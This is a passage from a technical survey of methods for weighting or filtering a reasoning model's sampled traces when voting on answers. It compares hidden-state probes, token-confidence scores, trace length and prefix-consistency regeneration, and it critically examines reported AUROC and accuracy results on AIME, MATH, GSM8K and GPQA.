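where h is the hidden state. Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones, while the language model itself stays unchanged. In a weighted vote, p can simply replace the trace confidence. If the right traces of a question average 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.2, the right answer can overcome a lead of almost four to one.

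Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, provided early evidence from six open reasoning models. They cut each trace into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another model extract the intermediate answer from each chunk and mark it right or wrong. Their probe, a small neural network, took the last layer's hidden state at each chunk's final token as input, though a linear probe often did about as well. The table shows AUROC for one of the six, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

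| Training questions | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but those trained on mathematics did worse on logic. When probes trained on other datasets were applied to AIME, their calibration worsened more than their ranking. Their calibration error was 0.25 to 0.31, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME. Poor calibration matters more for weighting than for filtering.

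Zhang and colleagues used the probe to end a trace once an intermediate answer scored above 0.85. On MATH, this cut token use by 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. They did not test voting. They also calculated AUROC over pooled answers to many questions, so a probe could score well partly by detecting which questions are easy.

### A probe can learn difficulty instead of correctness

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on the last-token hidden states of 100 traces, one for each of 100 MATH-500 problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, it reached an AUROC of 0.95 on new problems. But when it chose among 12 traces of the same problem, its choice was right only 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random trace and 75% for majority voting. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 70%, 72% and 75%, in the same order.

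The training data had only one trace per problem, so it contained no right and wrong traces of the same problem to compare. Yuan and colleagues also generated five traces for each of 50 problems. On the 18 problems where Qwen2.5-3B gave both right and wrong answers, the probe scores of right and wrong traces differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normal, that is an AUROC of about 0.65, far below 0.95. Yuan and colleagues did not test a weighted vote. It might still have helped, because picking the single highest-scoring trace usually does worse than majority voting even when the score is useful.

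Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained directly on the comparison that matters for voting. They sampled 64 traces per training problem and minimized the average of

log(1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

over all pairs of a right trace, with score s₁, and a wrong trace of the same problem, with score s₂. Adding the same amount to every score on a problem leaves this loss unchanged, so the scorer gains nothing by recognizing difficulty. The scorer is a small transformer with 2 million parameters that reads the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step.

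For Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning, the within-question AUROC was 0.71 on GSM8K and about 0.6 on MATH-500. With long reasoning, the AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.67 when the scorer read the whole trace and 0.74 when it read only the part after the reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.88. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states in the middle of a trace may reflect a mistake that the model later corrects. Scorers trained on GSM8K or MATH-500 also worked on OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems, where they beat a 55-million-parameter model that reads only the text. However, the experiments only test picking one trace out of eight and don't compare this with a majority vote.

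Hidden states may not be necessary for telling right answers from wrong ones. A text-only version of the *HSRM* scorer had a within-question AUROC of only 0.52 on GSM8K, but it was trained from scratch. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested stronger text-only scorers on models that run the same layers several times per token. On 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, a hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.74, while DeBERTa, a small pretrained language model given only the text, reached 0.72.

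Trained probes also give some wrong traces high scores. According to *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe missed errors more often when they came from gaps in the model's capability than when they were near misses. Wrong answers probably tend to outnumber right ones on questions beyond the model's ability, so the probe may be least reliable where the vote most needs correcting.

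### Voting with hidden states

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) used a probe's predictions as vote weights, with an adjustable parameter for their strength. With 16 samples per question, the weighted vote beat majority voting on every benchmark tested, for both a Qwen and a Llama model.

*CLUE* (Liang, Li et al., 2025) instead uses hidden states to filter traces. For each trace, it subtracts each layer's hidden state at the start of the reasoning from the one at the end. It averages these differences over 10,000 correct traces on older AIME and MATH problems to get a typical pattern for success. For each new question, it ranks 64 traces by their distance from this pattern and holds a plain vote among the closest 16. The table compares the accuracy of this vote, in percent, with that of majority voting and DeepConf.

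| Model | Benchmark | Majority | DeepConf | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 70.0 |
| | AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 43.3 |
| | GPQA | 44.4 | 40.2 | 44.4 |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| | AIME 2025 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 83.3 |
| | GPQA | 56.6 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| | AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| | GPQA | 61.1 | 62.1 | 62.6 |

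CLUE never did worse than majority voting here, but its gains amount to only a few questions. The largest gain, 13.3 points, is four AIME questions, and most of the other AIME gains are a single question. The GPQA results test transfer, because the success pattern came only from mathematics, and they show a net gain of nine correct answers out of 594.

How well CLUE works also depends on the model. For two models trained by imitating worked solutions, it barely matched majority voting on AIME 2024 or fell below it. Liang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning separates right from wrong reasoning more clearly because it penalizes errors. DeepSeek-8B is an exception, since it also learned by imitation but gained one question on each AIME test with CLUE.

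### One-Token Verification

*One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model itself as the scorer. As a model writes, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at each layer, and it uses this store to process later tokens. One-Token Verification (OTV) can insert a special token at any point in the trace. The model can use the whole store when it processes this token, whereas an ordinary probe receives only a hidden state that summarizes the store. A small network then converts the special token's final hidden state into a score between 0 and 1.

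Training adds small adjustments to the model's weights, called LoRA adapters. They are active only for the special token, so the model's normal output does not change. Each score takes about as much computation as generating one token.

OTV learns from a target for every position in a trace, based only on whether the final answer was right. At token t of a trace with T tokens, the target is

c(t) = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) · t/T,

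where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Halfway through, the target is 0.75 for a right trace and 0.25 for a wrong one. This formula favours short solutions. After 3,000 tokens, the target is 0.875 for a right trace of 4,000 tokens but only 0.69 for one of 8,000.

Zhuang and colleagues trained a separate scorer for each of three models, using eight traces per problem from DAPO17K, a set of competition-style maths problems. They tested on AIME, drawing 128 traces per question from a pool of 256 and averaging results over 64 draws. They scored each trace by averaging the scorer's output over the last 100 tokens. They then discarded the lowest-scoring half and summed the remaining scores for each answer. The table gives accuracy in percent. The reward-model column shows the best of five separate grading models on each test, chosen after seeing the results.

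| Model | AIME | One trace | Majority | DeepConf | Best reward model | OTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2024 | 60.3 | 75.4 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 83.3 |
| | 2025 | 46.7 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 66.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2024 | 26.3 | 44.2 | 45.7 | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| | 2025 | 19.3 | 28.4 | 31.9 | 29.5 | 33.9 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 2024 | 51.8 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| | 2025 | 36.4 | 41.8 | 44.8 | 48.2 | 49.6 |

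OTV scored highest in all six cases, beating majority voting by an average of 5.1 points, DeepConf by 3.3 and the best reward model by 3.1. The comparison favoured OTV in some ways, since it learned from each model's own traces while the reward models were used as published. DeepConf also discarded only half of the traces, not its usual 90%. In addition, the models made many errors that a better vote could correct. Qwen3-8B's majority vote scored 28.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 82.6% in Fu and colleagues' tests, presumably because the model ran without long reasoning here.

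Unlike DeepConf, OTV gets most of its gain from weighting. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, weighting all the traces by their OTV scores raised accuracy from 75.4% to 82.1%, and discarding the lowest half added only 1.2 points. OTV's training pushes the final scores of right and wrong traces towards opposite ends of the scale, so the weights can differ enough for an answer with clearly fewer votes to win. Here too, scores from the end of the trace work better. Weighting by the average score over the whole trace gave only 75.9%, probably because the targets for early tokens are all close to 0.5.

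The claimed token saving of up to 90% comes from a different use of the scores. One version drops the lower-scoring half of the traces every 300 tokens until one is left. With Qwen3-4B, this version scored 67.0% on AIME 2024 and 49.0% on AIME 2025, 8 and 17 points below an ordinary majority vote.

OTV's gains on AIME are within the uncertainty from having so few questions. Each model gained between two and four questions out of 60 across the two tests. All three models improved on both tests, but the six gains are not independent because the models answered the same questions.

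A larger test on GSM8K gives better evidence. Zhuang and colleagues trained OTV for two older 7-billion-parameter models on MetaMathQA, another set of mathematics problems. With 64 traces, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% for one model and from 80.6% to 84.5% for the other, while DeepConf gained less than a point. On 1,319 questions, these are net gains of about 40 and 52 correct answers. A net gain of 40 could plausibly be chance only if one method was right and the other wrong on roughly 400 questions, which is very unlikely.

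The learned score therefore improves the vote on questions similar to its training set. The experiments did not cover science questions or apply a scorer trained for one model to another model.

### Confidence Dynamics

*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* fits only one number per model and needs no hidden states. It uses DeepConf's token confidence but looks at how it changes along the trace. The confidence gain, G, is the average over the last tenth of the trace minus the average over the first tenth. With M as the average over the whole trace, the trace's score is

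s = M + β · G,

and an answer given by n traces receives

R = √n · (average of s over those traces).

The square root makes a popular answer easier to overturn. If a wrong answer leads by nine votes to one, the right answer needs an average score just over three times as high to win, rather than just over nine times.

The fitted number, β, sets how much the confidence gain counts. The researchers divided the model's mean confidence by the difference in average gain between right and wrong traces, and recommend a β between 0.5 and 1.5 times the result. They estimated it on one competition and applied it to the other three, repeating this with each competition as the source. They chose 10 for DeepSeek-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and 3 for Gemma-3-27B and QwQ-32B. For Gemma, this is slightly below the recommended range of 3.3 to 10. The square root was the same in all the main tests, so the cross-benchmark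 procedure covers only β.

On AIME 2024, confidence rose by an average of 0.98 in DeepSeek-8B's right traces and fell by 1.53 in its wrong ones. If both groups had a mean confidence of 17, their scores would be 26.8 and 1.7, a ratio of nearly 16 to 1. The ratio within a single question is probably smaller, because these averages pool easy and hard questions. The direction of the change in confidence does not always indicate whether a trace is right. In GPT-OSS-20B, for example, confidence rose in both groups, by 3.24 in right traces and 2.01 in wrong ones.

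The table gives average accuracy over AIME 2024 and 2025, BRUMO 2025 and HMMT 2025, with 512 traces per question. DeepConf keeps the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence.

| Model | One trace | Majority | DeepConf | Confidence Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 75.8 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 90.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.7 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 41.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.5 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
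| QwQ-32B | 69.7 | 75.0 | 78.3 | 80.0 |
| Average | 59.4 | 69.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |

These results include a question-by-question comparison, which most papers in this area lack. Across 480 combinations of model and question, Confidence Dynamics was right and majority voting wrong in 29, and the reverse held in 3. Chance would almost never produce such a split if the cases were independent, but they are not, because the four models answered the same 120 questions and the 29 wins could come from as few as eight of them.

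The results for single models avoid this problem. DeepSeek-8B and Gemma-3-27B each gained a net eight questions out of 120. A net gain of eight is statistically significant with up to two losses and just short of significant with three. All four models together had only three losses, so at least one of these two gains is significant. The advantage over DeepConf, 15 wins to 7, could easily be due to chance.

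The researchers argue that the change in confidence matters as well as its final level. When they replaced G with tail confidence alone, average accuracy fell from 74.6% to 70.2%. However, the replacement also changes the scale of the scores. Tail confidence is a large positive number for every trace, so multiplying it by β and adding it to the mean gives all traces similar weights, which is close to a plain vote. Subtracting a constant from tail confidence would have made the comparison fairer. The test therefore does not establish that confidence at the start of a trace is informative.

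They attribute the pattern to reinforcement learning, which rewards traces that reason differently but reach the same right answer, and so strengthens the ending of a trace more than its beginning. This explanation depends on the assumption that wrong answers are more scattered than right ones during training. The assumption is weakest on questions where the model tends to give the same wrong answer, which are also the questions on which majority voting fails.

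The method did carry over to science questions. On GPQA-Diamond, using the same settings as for mathematics, DeepSeek-8B scored 68.2% with majority voting, 70.7% with DeepConf and 72.2% with Confidence Dynamics. For this one model, Confidence Dynamics gained a net eight questions out of 198 over majority voting. Fu and colleagues had reported 72.5% for majority voting with the same model. The researchers attribute the difference to the prompts, so changing the prompt may matter as much as changing the voting rule.

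Transfer to other models is less clear, because fitting β requires labelled traces from each new model and the tests left out the Qwen3 family. Broader tests of confidence weighting have also been less favourable. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found no significant gain over majority voting in any of 280 comparisons.

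## Trace length and regenerated endings as rival signals

Probes need answers labeled correct or incorrect, and token confidence needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Two other signals need neither labels nor probabilities. The first is trace length, since wrong traces tend to be longer. The second is whether the model gives the same answer when it regenerates the end of a trace. Token confidence is worth computing only if it adds information beyond signals like these.

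### Why wrong traces run longer

*U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace on four benchmarks was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, though the two groups' lengths overlapped heavily. Those figures pool many questions, so they may mostly reflect question difficulty. *ShorterBetter* (2025) controlled for difficulty by comparing ten traces per problem, using only problems with both right and wrong answers. Wrong traces averaged 5,541 tokens longer for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 5,910 tokens longer for a 7-billion-parameter one.

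*Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* lists three likely reasons why wrong traces tend to be longer. A stuck model may repeat itself, and a longer argument has more places to go wrong. The third is GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that divides each trace's loss by its length. A long wrong trace then gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which encourages longer wrong traces.

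Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested the third explanation in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without that division. The AUROC of length, averaged over ten benchmarks, rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with the division and 0.591 without it. The division therefore does not explain the signal in this model, although both increases are small.

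### Does post-training create the signal?

Devic and colleagues tested six reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, mostly on multiple-choice questions about medicine, science and general knowledge. When trace length was used to predict correctness, its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 for the reasoning models and from 0.56 to 0.63 for the ordinary models tested for comparison. (A later paper quotes the range for reasoning models as 0.62 to 0.79.) They concluded that post-training fundamentally changes the relationship between length and correctness.

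Althoubi disagrees in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (September 2026). On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for four reasoning models and 0.878 for four models answering without reasoning. The highest value, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning post-training. Across all the benchmarks, length scored 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. Althoubi therefore attributes the difference between the two studies to answer format.

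Format cannot be the whole explanation, because two of Devic and colleagues' benchmarks require free-form answers. On one of them, TriviaQA, the AUROC of length was 0.61 for an ordinary Qwen model and 0.80 for Skywork-OR1, a reasoning model from the same family. The ordinary model's answers averaged 755 characters when right and 886 when wrong, while Skywork's averaged 2,666 and 4,601. Length can be informative only if it varies. Almost any model's answers vary in length on competition problems, but on trivia that variation may require post-training.

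Neither set of figures shows how useful length would be in a vote, which compares traces of the same question. Devic and colleagues generated one answer per question, so they could only compare different questions. This is also true of their finding that length worked better than chance among questions of similar difficulty. Althoubi drew eight traces per question, but the AUROCs must pool traces from different questions. One of the scores tested, the entropy of a question's eight answers, is the same for every trace of that question, so its AUROC within a question would be exactly 0.5, yet its average AUROC is 0.83 to 0.88.

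Even across questions, token probabilities were only slightly better than trace length as a confidence signal. Devic and colleagues scored answers from two reasoning models by the total log-probability of their tokens and got average AUROCs of 0.744 and 0.711, compared with 0.728 and 0.693 for length. Every extra token lowers the total, so this score also partly measures length.

### Counting "wait" and "maybe"

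Devic and colleagues counted six words of doubt, including "maybe", "perhaps" and "however", and found that the count predicted errors about as well as length did. But a longer text contains more of almost every word. In their reasoning models, length also correlated strongly with the number of tokens of the kinds at which the model was least certain what to write next (median above 0.8).

Althoubi removed the part of the hedging count that trace length could predict. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, this lowered the count's AUROC from 0.807 to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the count by length instead gave an AUROC of 0.611, so the result depends partly on how one corrects for length.

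Other evidence also suggests that a weak signal sometimes remains. Mallappa found slightly more of these words per thousand tokens in wrong traces. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared answers to the same items, controlling for length, and found denser hedging in wrong answers on one of two reasoning tasks but no clear difference on the other. *SELFDOUBT* measures whether explicit checks follow the expressions of doubt in a trace, which a word count misses.

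### Voting with the shortest traces

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) drew 20 traces for each question from each of four reasoning models. For each question, they compared the shortest trace, a random one and the longest, leaving out traces that never finished. The table gives accuracy in percent. The mathematics columns average results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

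| Model | Maths: shortest | Maths: random | Maths: longest | GPQA: shortest | GPQA: random | GPQA: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| R1-670B | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

In every row, choosing the longest trace lowers accuracy by more than choosing the shortest raises it. An unusually long trace is a strong sign that the answer is wrong, but unusually short traces are only slightly better than average. For R1-670B, almost all of the gain from choosing the shortest trace in mathematics comes from HMMT, where the shortest trace scored 83.3% and a random one 68.2%.

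The voting method short-m@k starts k traces in parallel, stops them all when the first m have finished reasoning, and takes an unweighted vote among those m. With m = 1, it beat majority voting when k was small, but majority voting overtook it for three of the four models as k grew. With m = 3, it beat majority voting for nearly all models and sample sizes and was up to 33% faster. The tests went only up to k = 10, so they do not show whether three short traces can compete with a vote over 64 or 512 traces. *OpenThoughts* (2025) also found that the shortest trace usually beat the longest on AIME 2024, but majority voting generally beat both.

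Stopping early saves time only if the hardware can run all the traces at once. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* points out that memory may run out before even the shortest one finishes. Its own method keeps every trace and gives it the weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b · L))),

where L is the trace's length in standard deviations above or below the average for the first question. The starting values are a = 0 and b = −1, so a trace one standard deviation shorter than average gets 0.73 and one that much longer gets 0.27. The method then adjusts a and b after each question, treating the majority answer as correct.

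The paper reports consistent gains over majority voting, short-trace selection and confidence weighting in tests on 11 models and eight datasets. However, the adjustment learns from wrong labels whenever the majority is wrong, which is when a vote most needs correcting. In Althoubi's tests of weighted voting, weighting by length brought no significant gain with eight traces.

### Regenerating the end of a trace

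Iwase and colleagues introduced *prefix consistency* in May 2026. Their method keeps the first 75% of each trace's tokens, has the model write a new ending, and compares the new answer with the old one. If the two match, that answer gets a weight of 1. If they differ, each answer gets a weight of 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on the version of the method.

Suppose five of seven traces answer 60 and the other two give the right answer, 72. After regeneration, both traces that gave 72 give it again. Of the five that gave 60, one repeats it and the others give 72, 48, 90 and 15.

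| Rule | 60 | 72 (correct) | Each other answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote on the original traces | 5 | 2 | 0 | 60 |
| Weight 1/2 when answers differ | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Weight 1/4 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 72 |
| Weight 1/8 | 1.5 | 2.125 | 0.125 | 72 |

With a weight of 1/2, the method is a plain vote among all 14 answers, old and new, with each counting half. The smaller weights give an extra advantage to answers that reappear.

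Iwase and colleagues used the same five reasoning models as for P(True) and DeepConf, on AIME 2025, BRUMO 2025, HMMT February 2026 and the science set, FrontierScience-Olympiad. Right answers returned more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The return rates ranged from 45% to 96% for right answers and from 14% to 62% for wrong ones. Because each trace either repeats its answer or does not, the within-question AUROC follows directly:

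AUROC = 0.5 + (return rate of right answers − return rate of wrong answers) / 2.

Prefix consistency had an average AUROC of 0.69 over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 0.57 for both tail confidence and P(True). It was the best predictor in 15 combinations. Tail confidence was better for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME and HMMT, and P(True) was better for Nemotron2-9B on three benchmarks. The largest advantage was for Ministral3-14B, where the AUROC was 0.65 to 0.76 with prefix consistency and 0.35 to 0.42 with tail confidence.

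These AUROCs may overstate how much the method adds to a vote. Suppose 60% of traces give the right answer, four wrong answers get 10% each, and the retained text has no influence on the new ending. The new ending would then reproduce a right answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, for an AUROC of 0.75. Yet the method would pick the most common answer, as a plain vote does. Part of the measured advantage may therefore reflect how common each answer is, which majority voting already counts, so accuracy and token use are better tests.

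### What regeneration costs and saves

If a new ending is as long as the old one, rewriting the last quarter of a trace adds 25% to the tokens generated, so 80 regenerated traces use about as many tokens as 100 plain ones. Iwase and colleagues counted these extra tokens in their comparison, but not the computation needed to process the retained text again, which is small if the software has kept that text in memory.

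Prefix consistency with the 1/8 weight needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than majority voting, and at most 21 times fewer, to reach 99% of majority voting's eventual improvement over a single trace.

The largest token savings depend on how slowly majority voting makes its last small gains. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, GPT-OSS-120B scores 33.8% with one trace and 50.0% with a very large vote. Majority voting achieves 90% of that improvement with 107,000 tokens per question but needs 2.5 million to reach 99%, a further gain of only about 1.5 points. Prefix consistency uses about a twentieth as many tokens as majority voting at the 99% target, and its best version uses about half as many at the 90% target.

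Prefix consistency can also raise the final accuracy. For Ministral3-14B, majority voting levels off at 57.6% on AIME 2025 and 69.8% on BRUMO 2025, while prefix consistency reaches 61.6% and 74.0% with 5 million tokens per question. Each gain is only slightly more than one question out of 30.

Regeneration can waste tokens when a single trace is already nearly as accurate as a vote. Nemotron3-30B scores 90.2% on AIME 2025 with one trace and 96.7% with a large vote, and prefix consistency needed more tokens than majority voting to reach the 99% target. Adaptive-Consistency, which stops sampling when the answer counts are clear enough, needed only about a fifth as many tokens as majority voting. Iwase and colleagues suggest combining it with prefix consistency but did not test this.

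### When the same error comes back

If a trace goes wrong in its first 75%, the regenerated ending builds on the mistake and may well repeat the wrong answer. If it does, prefix consistency gives that answer full weight. On AIME 2025, regenerated endings repeated GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers 62% of the time.

Iwase and colleagues worked out the consequences for a question with two possible answers. With enough traces, the right answer wins if its share of the original traces is greater than

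W / (R + W),

where R and W are the return rates of right and wrong answers. At GPT-OSS-120B's average rates on FrontierScience-Olympiad, 66% and 22%, the right answer needs only a quarter of the traces. But if a stable error returns 90% of the time and the right answer 60%, the right answer needs 60% of the traces. With 55%, it would win a plain vote but lose the weighted one.

The average return rates make such errors look rarer than they are, because they leave out questions on which every original trace was wrong. They also combine easy and hard questions. Right answers returned less often on questions that the model usually got wrong, while the return rate of wrong answers changed much less. The method's advantage therefore tends to shrink on the questions where a plain vote is most likely to fail. Cutting traces earlier would give the model more chance to avoid a mistake, but each regeneration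 would take more compute.

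## A test of what token confidence predicts: easy questions or correct answers

Most tests of confidence voting report only whether the final vote improved, which depends on the voting rule and the spread of answers as well as on the confidence scores. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou and colleagues directly measured how well token confidence scores separate right from wrong traces of the same question, and how well they separate questions that are easy for the model from hard ones.

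### The models, the traces and the logit gap

The test used five reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B, and two of Google's Gemma 4 models, E4B and 26B. Each model wrote 512 traces for every question in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, for a total of 660,480 traces. Zhou and colleagues then applied four token scores to these traces and averaged each score over the whole trace.

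Three of the scores are familiar: self-certainty over the 20 most probable tokens, entropy (with its sign reversed, so that higher means more certain) and the log-probability of the most probable token. The fourth is the *logit gap*. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, and the logit gap is the difference between the highest and the 20th highest:

Δ = z(1) − z(20) = log p(1) − log p(20).

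If the leading token has 90% of the probability and the 20th has one in ten million, the logit gap is 16.0. Changing the temperature multiplies every gap by the same factor, so it cannot change the ranking of a given set of traces. The logit gap is closely related to self-certainty, which equals the average gap between the leading token and each of the top 20, minus the log-probability of the leading token. As expected, the two scores give similar results, because that log-probability is near zero when the leading token has almost all the probability.

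### Stronger between questions than within them

The table gives averages over the three benchmarks. "Within" is the within-question AUROC, and "across" is the cross-question index, where 0.5 again means guessing.

| Model | Logit gap, within | Logit gap, across | Entropy, within | Top-token probability, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 | 0.499 | 0.493 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.502 | 0.501 |
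| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.666 | 0.667 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 | 0.732 | 0.482 | 0.471 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 | 0.510 | 0.508 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.532 | 0.528 |

Every score did better across questions than within them, for every model on every benchmark. In 34 of these 60 comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference lay entirely above zero.

Only the within-question figures matter for a vote. For GPT-OSS-20B, a correct trace has a larger logit gap than a wrong trace for the same question in about 53 of 100 pairs, barely better than chance. The logit gap also works less well on science questions (average within-question AUROC 0.583) than on AIME 2024 (0.624) and AIME 2025 (0.637).

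For four of the five models, entropy and top-token probability barely predict which answers to the same question are correct. Both depend mainly on the few leading tokens. The logit gap also reflects how much lower the alternatives score, and it doesn't need tokens far down the ranking. In a separate set of traces, the gap between the first and third tokens had an average AUROC of 0.614. Extending the gap to the 11th token raised the average to 0.625, and going further changed little.

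Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct for the mix of tokens in a trace, because the logit gap averages 23.1 on tokens containing digits and 14.6 on ordinary words. Leaving out digits and unclassified tokens raised the average within-question AUROC by only 0.008. Giving words, punctuation, symbols and digits equal weight raised the AUROC for four of the five models, by at most 0.023. The mix of tokens therefore adds some noise but does not explain why the signal is weak.

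### The same questions for both measures

The "within" and "across" columns cover different sets of questions. The within-question AUROC leaves out every question that a model always or never gets right. The cross-question index includes these, which are the easiest to tell apart.

Zhou and colleagues therefore recalculated the index using only questions with both kinds of trace, which left 865 of the 1,290 model-question pairs. For the logit gap, the index fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its advantage over the within-question AUROC shrank from 0.125 to 0.051 (95% interval −0.007 to 0.112). The interval for self-certainty also includes zero, while those for entropy and top-token probability do not. For Gemma 4-26B, the order reversed, with an index of 0.498 and a within-question AUROC of 0.568.

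Much of the apparent link between confidence and difficulty comes from the questions at the extremes, so it would be too strong to say that confidence measures difficulty rather than correctness. But the control does not improve the within-question figure of 0.615.

Difficulty here also means difficulty for one particular model. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it as the share of other models that get a problem wrong. On two sets of competition mathematics, average token entropy had a rank correlation of only 0.24 to 0.26 with this measure, compared with 0.49 to 0.57 for the length of the solution and about 0.51 for the variety of answers in repeated samples. The paper did not test self-certainty or the logit gap, which might have done better. But voting already produces answer counts, so a confidence score would have to improve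 on what those counts show about difficulty.

### Two ways the figures could mislead

If Zhou and colleagues had pooled all traces, the logit gap would have looked much better. Its pooled AUROC is 0.799, but the figure falls to 0.583 when the same calculation uses only pairs from the same question. (This differs from 0.615 because questions with more pairs count for more.)

*Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar drop on hard mathematics problems, where the AUROC of entropy-based scores fell from above 0.80 to between 0.60 and 0.75 under within-problem comparison. It also describes how some evaluations inflate AUROC by deciding only after seeing the right answers whether a high or a low score indicates correctness. This lifts the AUROC of even a random score above 0.5. When the direction was fixed in advance, the AUROC of the final token's entropy fell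 from 0.72–0.75 to 0.47–0.48. Zhou and colleagues always treat higher confidence as the sign of a right answer, so their figures are not inflated in this way.

They did not check whether trace length could explain the remaining signal. Mallappa did, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on easier problems. Ranking traces from shortest to longest gave a within-question AUROC of 0.715 on MATH-500 and 0.636 on GSM8K. Removing the part of DeepConf's lowest group confidence that was predictable from length lowered its AUROC to 0.486 on MATH-500 and 0.520 on GSM8K, both close to chance.

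This is partly because token confidence drifts slowly up and down, so a longer trace has more chances to reach a low point. A plain average avoids that effect, but in Mallappa's data it also lost its signal after the correction. Larger models on harder problems may behave differently, and the 0.615 needs the same check before anyone can say that confidence adds information beyond length.

### Early tokens and late tokens

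Zhou and colleagues next kept the traces fixed and changed only which tokens they scored. The table shows the results for the logit gap.

| Tokens scored | Within questions | Across questions |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.723 |
| Last 1,000 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| Whole trace | 0.615 | 0.740 |

Confidence in the first 1,000 tokens predicts a question's difficulty almost as well as confidence over the whole trace, but it does not predict which trace is right. Even the first 500 tokens give a cross-question index of 0.691. Confidence near the end does predict correctness, with a within-question AUROC of 0.651 for the last 5% of the trace. Removing the final answer from the last 1,000 tokens still leaves an AUROC of 0.628, so the signal does not come from the answer.

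Late tokens separate right traces from wrong ones better on average, but not in every case. Scoring the last 1,000 tokens instead of the whole trace raises the AUROC from 0.529 to 0.584 for GPT-OSS-20B but lowers it from 0.568 to 0.533 for Gemma 4-26B. With the last 500 tokens, the AUROC ranges from 0.429 to 0.791 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, so in at least one combination wrong traces tend to score higher than right ones.

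Ren, Rosenfeld and Thompson (2026) independently found the same pattern in *Early Signals, Strong Decisions*. With Qwen3-8B on four mathematics competitions, self-certainty had a within-question AUROC of 0.741 over the last 2,048 tokens and 0.547 over the first 4,096. On GPQA-Diamond the figures were 0.581 and 0.536. The first 1,000 to 2,000 tokens carried almost no signal.

These results count against stopping a trace very early for low confidence, because the choice among a question's traces is close to random at that point. In Mallappa's simulation on MATH-500 problems, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy with half the full compute, compared with 88.4% for the best rule that stopped low-confidence traces. On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of one another.

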